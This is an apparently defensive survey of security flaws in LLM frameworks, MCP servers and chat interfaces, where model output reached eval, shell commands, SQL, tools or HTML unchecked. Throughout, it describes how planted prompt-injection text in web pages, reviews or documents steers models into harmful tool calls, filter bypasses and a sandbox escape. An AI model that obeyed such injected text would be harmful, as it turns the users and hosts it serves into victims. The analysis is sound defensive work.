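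LangChain still uses the narrow design for ordinary arithmetic. Its current reference page, *LLMMathChain*, shows a calculator tool that prompts the model for a single-line mathematical expression and evaluates it with numexpr. The evaluator should reject anything else, so the developer no longer depends on the model to follow the prompt.

Langroid, another Python framework for LLM applications, had a similar flaw in LanceDocChatAgent, which answers questions about documents. The model filled in a query plan, and the agent used pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, to evaluate the expression in the plan's `dataframe_calc` field. The field's name suggests that the developers expected a calculation, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-46725* (May 2025), an attacker could use the field to run commands on the host.

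Unlike LangChain's developers, Langroid's kept the evaluator and, in version 0.53.15, began to sanitize its input "to tackle the most common attack vectors", according to NVD. They also added warnings to the documentation. Langroid's agent is safe if the filter recognises every harmful expression, whereas LangChain's calculator relies on numexpr being limited to arithmetic. The phrase "most common" suggests that Langroid's developers did not expect the filter to catch every attack.

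### Code execution as the feature

LangChain's PALChain is close to the border between the two kinds of case. It has the model write a Python program that solves a reasoning problem, then runs the program to get the answer. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) describes how its function for mathematical problems passed the model's code to `exec`. GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) adds a second function, for questions about coloured objects, and lists versions before 0.0.236 as affected. Both entries link to the same two code changes, and PALChain has another identifier, CVE-2023-36258. The catalogue therefore seems to hold several records of what may be a single missing check, which is one more reason to be careful with counts.

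PALChain at first ran whatever the model returned. Shen and colleagues describe what happened after this was reported. LangChain's developers added a filter that examined the structure of the generated program and rejected certain imports and function calls. Researchers soon bypassed it with a built-in function it did not cover. The developers blocked that function too, and researchers then bypassed the filter using Python's ability to inspect its own objects. After more rounds of this, a LangChain developer retitled one of the patches because it could not honestly be described as preventing arbitrary code execution. The developer wrote that approaches that filter out bad elements, rather than admit only good ones, were "impossible to guarantee". The team moved PALChain to a separate package for experimental code.

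Shen and colleagues think a list of permitted operations would have clashed with the open-ended way people use agents. That seems less convincing for PALChain than for most agents, because the functions named in its records deal with mathematics and puzzles about coloured objects. Programs for these problems need variables, loops and arithmetic, but hardly ever a file or a network connection, so such a list might have limited the feature only slightly.

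The objection is stronger for LangChain's Pandas Dataframe Agent, which answers questions about a table of data. Consumer Reports was experimenting with it so that people could search its product ratings in plain English, for example to find the lightweight snowblower with the highest overall score. The agent gets Python code from a model, runs all of it except the last line, and evaluates the last line to get the answer. Questions about data vary so much that it is hard to list in advance every operation a legitimate question might require.

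Include Security noticed a function in this path with "sanitize" in its name. It removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code. Models often wrap code in such marks, and Python would reject them as errors. The function therefore fixed badly formed output but could not block harmful code, though a reviewer who saw only its name might well have thought it could.

The database entry for this agent, CVE-2023-39659, recommended upgrading to LangChain 0.0.325 or later. Include Security read through the project's history to see how such a problem could have been fixed. Contributors had discussed a restricted form of Python, a cut-down container, and WebAssembly, a technology that can run code in isolation. An automated assistant closed three of these discussions without a resolution. The change listed in the databases as the fix was described as deprecating the agent,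 but it moved the code to the experimental package, where it still ran as before. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter at all and began trying other approaches.

LangChain later required developers to opt in before using the agent. The change, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, makes them set `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default. The accompanying text warns against untrusted inputs and says that safe use requires a specially sandboxed environment. LangChain still does not check the code the model generates.

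Langroid's TableChatAgent, which also answers questions about tables, appears in two records. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) covers the earlier flaw, in which the agent evaluated expressions with pandas. Langroid fixed it in the same release as the LanceDocChatAgent flaw by adding a default filter and warnings. In February 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) described a way to bypass the filter, which it calls a WAF (web application firewall, a product that screens web traffic for known attacks). One part of the filter returned a value on bad input when it should have stopped with an error, and some of Python's internal attributes were still accessible. Version 0.59.32 fixed the bypass.

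The two TableChatAgent records are evidence of different degrees of trust. Before the first, Langroid evaluated the expression with no filter. By the second, its developers had decided that model output could be hostile and had written a filter to reject such output, but they still trusted anything the filter let through. An assessment in the 2026 record by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates the technical impact as total, so a partial check that fails can be as serious as no check.

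### One LlamaIndex feature through three records

LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine does much the same job as LangChain's dataframe agent. GitLab's August entry, *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), states that LlamaIndex versions up to 0.7.13 let a remote attacker run code through `exec`. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-148* (2023) gives 0.7.14 as the fixed version, while Mend, a security company, gives 0.9.14 in its own entry, also called *CVE-2023-39662* (2023). GitLab's entry links to two code changes, so OSV and Mend may have treated different ones as the fix.

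LlamaIndex's protection included a function called `safe_eval`, which inspected the model's code before running it. Two records from 2024 describe ways around this function. NVD's *CVE-2024-3098* describes its flaw as a bypass of CVE-2023-39662 and attributes it to insufficient validation. NVD's *CVE-2024-3271* adds that the check looked for underscores in the code. Python marks many of its internal names with underscores, so banning them is a quick way to keep generated code away from the interpreter's internals, but code without underscores can still do harm.

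LlamaIndex's documentation gave conflicting accounts of how safe the feature was. In the reference for version 0.9.48, *Pandas Query Engine* warned that arbitrary code execution was possible and advised against production use without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines. A how-to guide, also titled *Pandas Query Engine*, said the project had measures to "prevent arbitrary code execution", such as a ban on private methods. The guide's example imports the feature from `llama_index.core`, a layout introduced after 0.9.48, so the reassurance was still available after the warning was published. Developers may have believed whichever page they read first.

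A developer preparing an update then announced on LlamaIndex's community site that the feature would move to an experimental package, because "it allows for arbitrary code execution". The current guide, LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, no longer promises to prevent this. It mentions "some level of filtering" and repeats the advice about sandboxes and virtual machines. The conditions for safe use changed as follows:

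| Stage | What happened to the model's code | What had to be true for this to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7.13 | It reached `exec` | The model writes only harmless operations on the table |
| With `safe_eval` | A filter inspected it first | Harmful code always contains something that the filter recognises |
| In the experimental package | A filter inspects it, and a warning tells developers to isolate it | Whoever builds an application with the feature has isolated it |

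LlamaIndex first narrowed its assumption that the model's code was safe, then stopped offering any assurance that it was. The program still has no built-in barrier that would make hostile code harmless. Safety now depends on other developers taking precautions, which a warning cannot ensure.

The move also affected what the public record can show. In June 2024, LlamaIndex responded to a security company's report by saying that the project's security policy exempts all code in the experimental package from CVEs, since the risk is already known and the documentation and code carry prominent warnings. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) reproduces the response. The policy is partly reasonable, because users would learn little from a record saying that a code-running tool runs code. But someone who counted LlamaIndex's CVEs by year could mistake the change in policy for an improvement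 in the code.

### Model-written database queries

A developer whose program runs model-written queries makes the same kind of assumption, but has better ways to limit the damage. Shen and colleagues describe how CVE-2024-23751 arises in LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature. The program fills a template with the user's question, a description of the database tables and the name of the SQL dialect; the user controls only the question. The model returns an SQL statement, which a parser extracts and passes to the database. A question about total sales produces a statement that only reads data, but nothing checked that every statement did. A user who got the model to write a statement that deletes a table could therefore have the program delete it.

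LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain was a similar feature. NVIDIA reported a vulnerability in it in April 2023, and LangChain later removed the feature from its core library. In both features, the prompt described the intended use as answering questions, but the database connection determined what the queries could do.

In Langroid's SQLChatAgent, the subject of NVD's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), the harm an attacker could do depended on the privileges of the agent's database account. The agent turns questions into SQL, and it ran the model's statements as written. Some databases let sufficiently privileged accounts read files on the server or start programs there. If the agent used such an account, an attacker who could shape its input could run code on the database host. The record, published in June 2026, is accordingly labelled as both SQL injection and code injection. An agent with a less privileged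 account would have sent the same statements, but the database would have refused the most dangerous ones.

NVD notes that the influence could come indirectly, through data returned to the model, so the attacker did not need to be the person asking questions. This closely resembles second-order SQL injection. Suppose a shop uses such an agent to look through customer reviews, and one customer writes a review that contains instructions. When an employee later asks an innocent question, the agent fetches the stored review, and the model reads it before writing the next query.

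From version 0.63.0, Langroid parses each statement and by default accepts only `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data. LangChain's developers never managed to draw up a similar list of permitted operations for PALChain. Such a list is easier to write for SQL, which has a limited set of statement types that a parser can tell apart. Langroid also blocks some dangerous patterns in each dialect, presumably because a `SELECT` statement can call functions that do more than read.

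Even a perfect filter of this kind would not stop a query from reading another customer's orders, because that query is also a `SELECT`. If different users should see different rows, the database account or some other code has to enforce that. Developers who want the old behaviour for trusted deployments can set `allow_dangerous_operations`, much as LangChain's users can opt in to running Python.

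### The argument that the user already has the power

People disagree about whether such features are flawed. Snyk, a security company, published an advisory on LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature in January 2024 but later revoked it. The amended entry, *SQL Injection* (2024), states that the behaviour "was deemed not a vulnerability".

One argument for this view is that a flaw is hardly a vulnerability if it gives nobody any new power. If a program lets people ask for code or queries and then runs them, those people can already run code or queries, so they gain nothing by wording a request maliciously.

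Running generated code directly works for a tool that one person runs on their own machine with their own data. An analyst who asks a model for pandas code about her own spreadsheet could already delete her files without the model's help. LLMMathChain's score of 9.8 assumes an attacker who reaches the program over a network and has no privileges there, so someone who runs it locally could fairly regard the score as much too high.

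The user could still lose data to a mistake. MetaGPT, an agent that develops software, runs the programs it writes to test them. Shen and colleagues give the example of a system clean-up utility, which has to delete files during the test and could delete the wrong ones. The user already had the power to delete those files but never chose to. The argument about the user's existing power concerns attackers, so it doesn't justify leaving out a sandbox that would protect against errors.

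On a hosted service, the person asking doesn't own the machine, and a visitor who may ask a website for a chart has no right to the passwords on its server. OSV's entry for TableChatAgent gives a "public-facing LLM application" as an example of the risky case. PandasAI is a data analysis tool that runs model-written Python by design. *Privacy & Security*, from PandasAI, similarly recommends a sandbox for applications whose users might try to manipulate the model. PandasAI's developers present code execution as a powerful capability, but do not assume that everyone who can use it should control the host.

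A flaw may also give users more power than they already have, as when someone allowed to query a database becomes able to run programs on the computer that hosts it. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* includes a scoring note on VectorSQLDatabaseChain, another LangChain component. According to the note, a legitimate user can already query the database, so the flaw gives them no extra access to its data. The score is based on harm to the operating system, where the user could copy files out or open remote connections.

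The argument also holds only if the user wrote everything that shaped the code, which can be untrue even on a private laptop. HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* describes a LlamaIndex integration in which a model wrote code after reading a source such as a web page. Hidden text on the page could change the code, which the program would then run. Whoever wrote the page could therefore attack the user by running code on the user's machine. The shop employee who asks about customer reviews faces the same risk.

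How easily an attacker can shape the prompt also affects severity ratings. In *CVE-2024-12911*, Red Hat rated a LlamaIndex flaw only moderate, partly because an attacker would need to manipulate a user-controlled prompt. That is hard if only staff can write to the prompt, but much easier if the prompt includes text from any web page the program visits.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langroid are frameworks, so their developers cannot know which of these situations applies. The same component may run on a student's laptop, behind a company login and on a public website. Options such as `allow_dangerous_code` leave the decision to the application's developer, who can tell which situation applies. But that developer may set the option once, while trying out an example on a laptop, and the setting stays the same if the program later moves to a public server.

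The rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied its input accounts for changes in who that is, and NVIDIA recommends much the same for each call to an outside service. Under this rule, when an analyst uses the tool on her own spreadsheet, the generated code can do whatever she can. If she puts the same tool online, the code should have only the visitor's privileges. If the tool then reads a web page, the code should have only the privileges of the page's author, who should have none on her server.

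## Records in which the model's choice of action was obeyed

A program can let a model take actions without running any code the model writes. The program offers the model a list of tools, which are functions a developer wrote in advance, and the model replies with a tool call that names a function and fills in its arguments. Several records describe attackers who could read files, run commands or reach other people's servers because a model could make these choices. They could do this even though the developer decides what each function can do, which makes tool calls look safer than running model output in a Python interpreter.

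### From text to action

Suppose the sums program also orders stock. Its developer writes a function that takes a product and a quantity and places an order through the shop's account with the supplier. The program gives the model the function's name, a one-sentence description and a list of its arguments. When the shop's owner asks for more notebooks, the model returns text containing the function's name, "notebooks" and "40". Another part of the program reads this text and calls the matching function, which places the order.

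MCP divides this work between two programs, which often have different authors. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. An MCP server publishes the names, descriptions and expected inputs of its tools. A client, which is part of the agent, passes these to the model with the user's request. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, the client sends the call to the server, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The model then reads the result and may call another tool. The model is never given a tool's code, so it has to rely on the description.

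The tool call does not show who wanted the action. If a line in the supplier's price list led the model to order 4,000 notebooks, the order would arrive as a valid one from the shop. The program would then be a confused deputy, using its right to spend the shop's money on behalf of a supplier who has no such right. An ordinary permission check would not stop the order, because the program is allowed to place orders. A better check would depend on whose text prompted the order, but the model has already combined the owner's request and the price list into one reply.

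Records seldom state whose privileges a call ran with. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025), which covers command injection in the MCP server mcp-package-docs, is an exception. It states that an attacker's code would run "under the server process's privileges". For most other records, readers have to infer this from what the tool does.

Each person who could stop a bad tool call may be relying on something else to stop it. The tool's author may expect the model to send sensible arguments, while the agent's author may expect the tool to check them. Both may expect the user to reject any remaining bad calls when an approval prompt asks for consent. Each of these three assumptions failed in at least one record.

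### Tools that expected sensible arguments

The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server converts PDFs, web pages and other material to Markdown, a simple text format. One of its tools fetches existing Markdown files. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an attacker could write a prompt that, once it reached the agent, let the agent read any file on the server's machine. The server opened the file with the permissions of the account that had started the server. On a personal computer, that account usually belongs to the owner, whose private files the attacker could not otherwise open.

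The tool's declared input is text, described as the "Absolute path to file of markdown'd text", according to a copy of the code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Any file path fits the declared type, including the path to a file of passwords. According to the description, the model should supply the path to a Markdown file, but no code enforced this before the fix.

According to Miggo, a security company, the patched function converts the path to a standard form and rejects files without a Markdown extension. It can also confine the tool to one directory, but in the code on Glama this limit applies only if the server's operator has set one. When Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025) appeared on 28 May, the fix was in the project's code but not yet in a release.

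Two other MCP servers placed the model's arguments in shell commands. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) covers create-mcp-server-stdio, whose tool for finding which program is using a network port inserted the port number into a shell command. Because a shell treats some characters as the start of a new command, an argument containing them could run other commands. Debian's *CVE-2025-52573* describes the same mistake in ios-simulator-mcp, a server for operating a simulated iPhone. Its tool for tapping the screen put the coordinates, the duration and the device's identifier into a shell command.

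As with LangChain's calculator, the sink could do far more than the task required. Tapping a screen takes only a few numbers and a device name, never a second command. OSV recommends using `execFile` instead, which fixes the program to run and passes its arguments separately. Like a parameterised query in SQL, this prevents the arguments from being interpreted as commands, whatever the model writes.

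The advisory for create-mcp-server-stdio scores the flaw 9.3 on the assumption that the attack works, which may overstate the danger. The code it quotes declares the tool's port argument to be a number. If the server enforces that declaration, it would reject text with shell characters before building the command, and the advisory does not explain how an attacker would get around this. Pasting the argument into the command is still poor practice, because a later developer could loosen the declaration without realising that the command's safety depends on it.

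The package's name also suggests that the flaw might have spread to other projects. By convention, JavaScript packages whose names begin with "create" set up a new project for another developer, so the port tool may have been sample code meant for people to copy and adapt.

It is often hard to tell from a record whether a model was involved. Liran Tal reported both shell flaws, according to OSV and CIRCL's *GHSA-6f6r-m9pv-67jw* (2025), and explained in both advisories that an attacker could trick a model into sending the harmful arguments. But GitLab's *CVE-2025-54994* (2025) summarises the port flaw in one sentence without mentioning a model, and NVD's *CVE-2025-52573* (2025) gives the usual weakness label for command injection. GitLab's entry for mcp-package-docs attributes a very similar flaw to unvalidated "user input". All three servers put arguments into a shell command without adequate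 checks, but a reader of only the shorter entries would see no connection to language models.

To study how common such flaws are, Shi and colleagues collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers from the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub issues. Forty of the flaws take effect when the model calls a tool, and the other 13 when the server registers its tools with the client. Command injection accounts for 27 of the 53, and path traversal for 9.

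The researchers also examined what tool authors tell the model, using 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. About 65% of the tool descriptions cover only what the tool does, and 28% add conditions such as the required input. Only 7% contain any security guidance, as do 1.8% of the descriptions of individual arguments. The researchers conclude that security is "implicitly delegated to the LLM itself". That is slightly overstated for any single tool, because an author who checks the arguments in code doesn't need to warn the model about them. In the 53 flawed cases, though, any checks in the code were inadequate.

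Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 792 malicious prompts based on the flaws they had collected. With the original tool descriptions, 57% of the attempts succeeded. A general warning about such flaws reduced this to 22%, and a description of the particular risk reduced it to 7%. When the model also had to reconsider each call before making it, 0.04% of attempts succeeded.

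GPT-4o could recognise most of the harmful calls when told to look for them, but it often made them when it had only the tools' descriptions. The 57% figure comes from prompts designed to cause harm, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs in everyday use, and newer models may do better. A description of the wrong vulnerability also reduced the success rate, to 10%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the model more cautious in general.

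Shi and colleagues present better descriptions as an alternative to changing the server's code. Descriptions are easy to add, and they may be the only option for someone who cannot change the server. But a model still makes the decision, and the flaw stays in the server, where another client could reach it directly. A developer who adds only a warning is making the fifth assumption, that instructions will keep the output safe.

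### Agents that left the checking to the tool

The agent's author can also check a call before passing it on. Mattermost's AI plugin had a tool for Jira, a task tracker. According to GCVE, the plugin did not restrict which domains it would contact, so a logged-in user could use prompt injection to extract data from any server the victim could reach.

This is a particularly clear case of a confused deputy, because the attacker and the victim both have accounts but with different access. For example, a finance manager might have access to a payroll server that a junior colleague does not. If the colleague's text leads the plugin to contact that server while it is working for the manager, the colleague benefits from the manager's access. Checking that the manager is allowed to use the server would not prevent this.

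A Jira tool needs to reach the organisation's Jira server. An administrator could probably enter that server's address once in the settings, and the model would then have no reason to choose the domain. Mattermost's staff found the flaw, and the company fixed it in version 10.6.0 and in updates to three older versions. Its severity score is low partly because the attack is difficult, the attacker needs an account and the victim has to do something.

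An agent's developer may not know that the model can call a particular function. Microsoft (2026) described an example in May 2026, a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents (CVE-2026-25592). One of the framework's plugins runs model-written Python in an isolated cloud sandbox, the kind of protection that LangChain and LlamaIndex tell developers to provide for themselves. The plugin also has helper functions that run on the agent's own machine and move files in and out of the sandbox.

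In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the machine to save a file from the sandbox. No code checked the location. An attacker who could influence the prompt could use this to escape the sandbox and take control of the machine.

Omitting the check made sense while only the developer's own code called the helper, since developers have no reason to attack their own machines. The mark changed who supplied the path but not the code inside the helper, so someone who reviewed only that code could have missed the flaw. The trust boundary had moved to a function whose author probably never expected untrusted input. The upload helpers in the .NET and Python versions had the reverse problem. They accepted any local path, so a prompt injection could send private files into the sandbox.

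Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the download helper. It also added a check that compares the path with a list of permitted directories when a developer's code calls the helper. Similar protections exist for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), which scores the flaw 9.9, gives a workaround for people who cannot upgrade: a filter that inspects each call to the two helpers and allows only approved paths. The filter is part of the agent, so the agent's developer could have added one before anyone reported the flaw. But few developers would think to filter calls to a function if they do not know the model can call it, or if they expect Microsoft's plugin to check those calls.

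Microsoft found a second flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in a Semantic Kernel search feature and demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool pasted the city into a Python expression that selects matching records and ran it with `eval`, so an argument that looked like data could become part of a program.

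Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and written a validator that rejected expressions containing certain names. The remaining expressions ran without Python's usual built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers bypassed the validator, much as others had bypassed LangChain's filter for PALChain. The new version allows only listed operations, such as comparisons, arithmetic and approved function calls, and still blocks some dangerous attributes. Such a list is practical here because selecting hotels by city needs far fewer of Python's features than PALChain's programs do.

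Microsoft attributes both flaws to the way frameworks and tools trust what the model sends, not to the model itself. It advises developers to treat every argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. This is stricter than assuming the arguments will be sensible, and it applies equally to tool developers and agent developers.

A program can also gain authority from where it runs. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, another of its tools for building agents, that let a web page attack the machine running the agent. Services on a computer often accept connections from the same computer without a password, on the reasonable assumption that these come from its owner. That assumption is unsafe when an agent can both visit untrusted websites and contact those services. Microsoft recommends that such services authenticate whoever connects. It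 fixed the flaw before the affected part was released on Python's public package index, so users who had installed AutoGen Studio from there were not exposed. Developers may fix many flaws during development without leaving a vulnerability record.

### What approval prompts can catch

An approval prompt shows the user the tool and arguments the model has chosen, then waits for an answer. In principle, this solves the confused deputy problem, because the user authorizes a specific call after seeing what it will do. For example, the shop's owner would presumably refuse to order 4,000 notebooks if prompted.

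None of the six records in the table below mentions an approval step, so the column on users relies mostly on the severity scores.

| Flawed tool | Whose authority the call carried | What limited the arguments before the fix | Whether a user had to act | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-markdownify-server, file tool | The account running the server | The path had to be text | Yes, according to the score | Only Markdown files, with an optional limit to one directory |
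| create-mcp-server-stdio, port tool | The account running the server | A declaration that the port is a number | No, according to the score | Fixed in 0.0.13; the advisory recommends passing arguments separately |
| ios-simulator-mcp, tap tool | The account running the server | No effective check for shell characters | Not recorded | Fixed in 1.3.3 |
| Mattermost, Jira tool | The victim, through servers they could reach | No limit on domains | Yes, according to the score | Fixed in 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 and 9.11.10 |
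| Semantic Kernel, file download | The process running the agent | No check on the location | No, according to the score | The model can no longer call it; developers' calls go through a path check |
| Semantic Kernel, search | The process running the agent | A list of forbidden names | One prompt was enough in Microsoft's demonstration | A list of permitted operations |

A "yes" in that column means that, under CVSS, a person other than the attacker has to take part. This could be as simple as asking the agent to read a document, so a "yes" does not show that anyone approved the call. The description of the mcp-markdownify-server flaw suggests something of this kind, since the attack begins when the agent reads the attacker's prompt. A "no" is more informative because it means the scorers of those two flaws assumed that an attack could succeed without any help from the user, including an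 approval.

Developers of MCP servers cannot count on an approval prompt. The client controls whether one appears, and the same server may work with many clients, including some that prompt before every call and some that never do. An agent that runs overnight or answers customers on a website may have nobody available to approve its calls.

Users also have to understand what they are approving. The shop's owner knows how many notebooks the shop needs, but someone who approves a tap on a simulated phone may look only at the tool's name and miss extra characters after a coordinate. To stop the Semantic Kernel attack, a user would have had to realise that saving a file in a particular folder was dangerous. People who approve dozens of harmless calls a day will probably start to read them less carefully.

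Sometimes an attacker can avoid the approval step altogether. The flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools allowed this because text sent to the model could affect whether the approval step worked, so the safeguard depended on the output it was meant to control. An approval step is useful only if the program enforces it regardless of what the model returns.

The security feature that an attacker could bypass in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code may also have been an approval prompt, since coding assistants often ask before they change files or run commands. Microsoft labelled the flaw as both a failed protection mechanism and a failure to validate output. The record on GCVE does not identify the feature, which is a significant omission for anyone who wants to know whether approval works.

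Coding agents often have several safeguards, including permission checks and filters, but these do not always stop an attack. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) triggered 44 flaws in five popular agents with the agents' own guardrails switched on.

### When the failures combine

Shifat and colleagues labelled 7 of their 100 advisories with all three of prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. If the sample is representative, the true share is probably between about 4% and 12%.

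They describe these cases as a chain in which an attacker's text influences the arguments of a tool call, the program does not restrict those arguments, and the program passes them to something that can execute them. In the shop, the chain would begin with the supplier's price list. The program would then accept an order for 4,000 notebooks without checking the quantity, and the shop's account would have no spending limit. Either a maximum quantity or a spending limit would stop the order, even if the model followed the instructions in the price list.

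The three labels overlap far more often than they would by chance. If they were unrelated, fewer than one advisory in 100 would be likely to have all three. Prompt injection appears in 18 of the 100 advisories, and 13 of those also have at least one of the other two labels. Some overlap is unsurprising, because prompt injection does little damage when the model's output has no effect, so a reporter who wants to show that it matters will usually look for a tool that the model can misuse.

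The figure of seven depends on how reporters describe flaws. Shifat and colleagues use the port tool in create-mcp-server-stdio as their main example of the full chain, and they say the ios-simulator-mcp flaw follows the same path. Both advisories come from Liran Tal, who explained the role of prompt injection in each. If he had written only about unvalidated input, as GitLab's entry for mcp-package-docs does, the annotators would have had less reason to use the prompt injection label. The full chain also might not work in the create-mcp-server-stdio example, because the tool declares that the port must be a number.

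Developers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, the first part of the chain, but they have more control over the later parts, where they can check arguments and limit what a tool can do. In the six records in the table, the fixes with a published description mostly keep the tool and restrict its arguments. Only the fix for Semantic Kernel's download helper took a tool away from the model, and the developers had never meant the model to have it.

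## Records in which output was displayed or parsed without checks

A program that only displays or parses a model's reply can still execute part of it, because browsers and parsers can run code in the text they process. In most of the records below, the developers intended only for a browser to show the reply or a parser to read it.

### How a browser turns text into active content

A web page mixes text with markup, which the browser recognizes by a few special characters, mainly angle brackets. Markup can make a word bold or contain a script. If a program inserts a model's reply into a page unchanged, the browser treats any markup in the reply as part of the page. A script in the reply then has the same access as the page's own scripts, so it may be able to steal the token that keeps the user logged in or send requests in the user's name.

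The simplest defence is escaping, which replaces the special characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. If the sums program only shows an explanation of the notebook price in plain text, it can escape the whole explanation without losing anything.

Models write tables, links and code samples in Markdown, which chat interfaces usually convert to HTML, the markup language of web pages. Escape, a company that sells security testing, explains that the Markdown standard lets raw HTML pass through. One common converter, react-markdown, displays this HTML as plain text by default, but developers can add a plug-in that renders it. They then need a sanitizer such as DOMPurify, which removes dangerous tags and attributes.

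### Chat interfaces that displayed live markup

NVD's *CVE-2024-1602 Detail* attributes a flaw in LoLLMs WebUI, a browser interface for language models, to inadequate sanitization and validation of model output. The flaw let an attacker run a script in a user's browser. The script could send a request to a part of the LoLLMs server that executes code, so a flaw in how output was displayed could give the attacker control of the machine.

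The severity score for such a flaw depends on whether the scorer counts this second step. Enginsight's *CVE-2024-1602* lists a score of 8.8 from huntr and 6.1 from NIST. NIST rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as limited, which fits a script that stays in the browser. Huntr presumably counted the code execution.

The LoLLMs record's description lists the handling of both user input and model output as affected, so it does not support the idea that developers escape what users type but trust what the model writes. The records for other chat interfaces show checks that differ between parts of the interface, rather than between user input and model output.

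AnythingLLM, a program for chatting with a model about documents, is the clearest example. It displayed each reply first as it arrived and later as a saved message. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32626 Detail*, the component for saved messages sanitized them with DOMPurify, but the one for arriving replies did not. Both components displayed the same model output, so the developers cannot have consistently regarded it as safe. Whoever wrote the component for arriving replies may have forgotten the step or assumed that other code did it. In the desktop version, a script in a reply could run code on the user's computer because of insecure settings in Electron, a framework for building desktop programs from web pages.

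OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026) describes another flaw in AnythingLLM. The Markdown converter did not escape an image's alternative text, the description that stands in for an image. DOMPurify cleaned the converter's output everywhere except in the component for chart captions, the text the model writes around a tool call that creates a chart. An attacker could therefore plant text in a shared document to influence a caption and run a script in the browser of every colleague who opened the conversation. The record lists version 1.12.0 as affected, while the record for the first flaw, which involved arriving replies, covers versions up to 1.11.1, so the faulty image rule seems to have remained after the first flaw was fixed.

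Open WebUI, another chat interface, is similarly inconsistent in how it treats files. Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via unsanitized Office/Excel/DOCX file preview rendering* counts 23 places where the code inserts raw HTML, of which 9 use DOMPurify. The other 14 include previews of Office files that users upload, though some of the 14 may insert only HTML that is already safe. If developers also forget to sanitize users' files, a missing check on a model's reply is weak evidence that they trusted the model in particular.

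Escape suggests that developers might overlook model output because it arrives from the company's own server and looks like internal data, whereas Markdown used to come from an identifiable person who had typed it into a form. This explanation is plausible, and the mistake would resemble the one behind second-order SQL injection, but Escape presents no evidence of what developers believed.

Lobe Chat was designed to display some model output as live content. OSV's *GHSA-m79r-r765-5f9j* (2025) describes how the model could mark part of a reply as an "artifact", which the interface rendered instead of showing as text. One kind of artifact was an SVG image, which is written as markup and can contain scripts. Lobe Chat inserted the SVG directly into the page, so a script in it could run. In the desktop version, the script could also make Lobe Chat open a local file, including another program,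 because Lobe Chat did not check the request.

Lobe Chat's developers kept the feature, but according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59417*, they now pass SVG artifacts through DOMPurify with strict lists of permitted tags and attributes. This is easier than restricting general-purpose Python, because pictures consist of shapes, colours and text and rarely require a script.

According to Escape, a script that a user persuades a model to return can reach other people, because users share transcripts and pass them to support staff, whose accounts may have more privileges. This answers the objection, which could also be made about code execution, that such users attack only themselves. The user may not have written the harmful text either. The Lobe Chat advisory lists malicious web pages, compromised MCP servers and other tools as possible sources.

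### Why developers do not simply escape everything

If a chat interface escaped all markup, tables would appear as rows of punctuation and links would not work. Developers therefore have to decide which markup to keep, and each kind they support is another chance to make a mistake.

Open WebUI escaped most special characters in replies, but it treated code samples separately from other text. KoreLogic's *KL-001-2024-005* (2024) describes how mismatched markers around the samples could make the program mistake one kind of text for the other and leave some markup active. The display was therefore safe only if the Markdown was well formed.

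Rapid7's *CVE-2026-70492* describes a later flaw in how Open WebUI displayed mathematical formulas, which it typeset with the KaTeX library. When KaTeX failed in one particular way, Open WebUI inserted the original formula into the page as HTML instead of as text. The developers presumably wanted the reader to see something when typesetting failed. Tests with ordinary formulas would never have reached this code.

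Libraries that render formulas, diagrams and coloured code also produce HTML. Escape points out that a sanitizer placed after these libraries can remove their output, so developers may move it ahead of them to get the feature working again. The sanitizer then cleans the text before the dangerous markup exists. Streaming causes another problem, because the browser displays part of a reply before the whole reply can be checked.

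Ma and colleagues write that anyone who repairs a rendering flaw finds it hard to block an attacker's markup without breaking harmless formatting. One of their four rendering cases is CVE-2024-3402, in which ChuanhuChatGPT displayed replies with sanitization turned off.

### Parsers that did more than read

A model returns only text, so if the shop's ordering function needs a quantity, a parser has to turn the characters "40" into the number 40. It may have to turn other text into a list or a table. A carefully written parser has a separate conversion for each type. Developers may be tempted to use Python's `eval` instead, because numbers and lists are valid Python expressions and `eval` can convert them all in one line of code. A command that starts another program can also be a valid expression, and `eval` would run it.

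The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, used `eval` in a parser that converted the arguments in tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a model that writes code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the parser called `eval` when a tool's definition did not give an argument's type or gave one that the parser did not recognise. If the server's operator had turned on tool calling and selected this parser, an authenticated user who got the model to put code in such an argument could run that code on the server.

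Unlike the flaws in which a tool misused its arguments, this one lay in the parser, which ran the code before the tool received the argument. Even careful checks in the tool could not have prevented this, and the tool's author probably had no reason to expect that converting a value could execute it.

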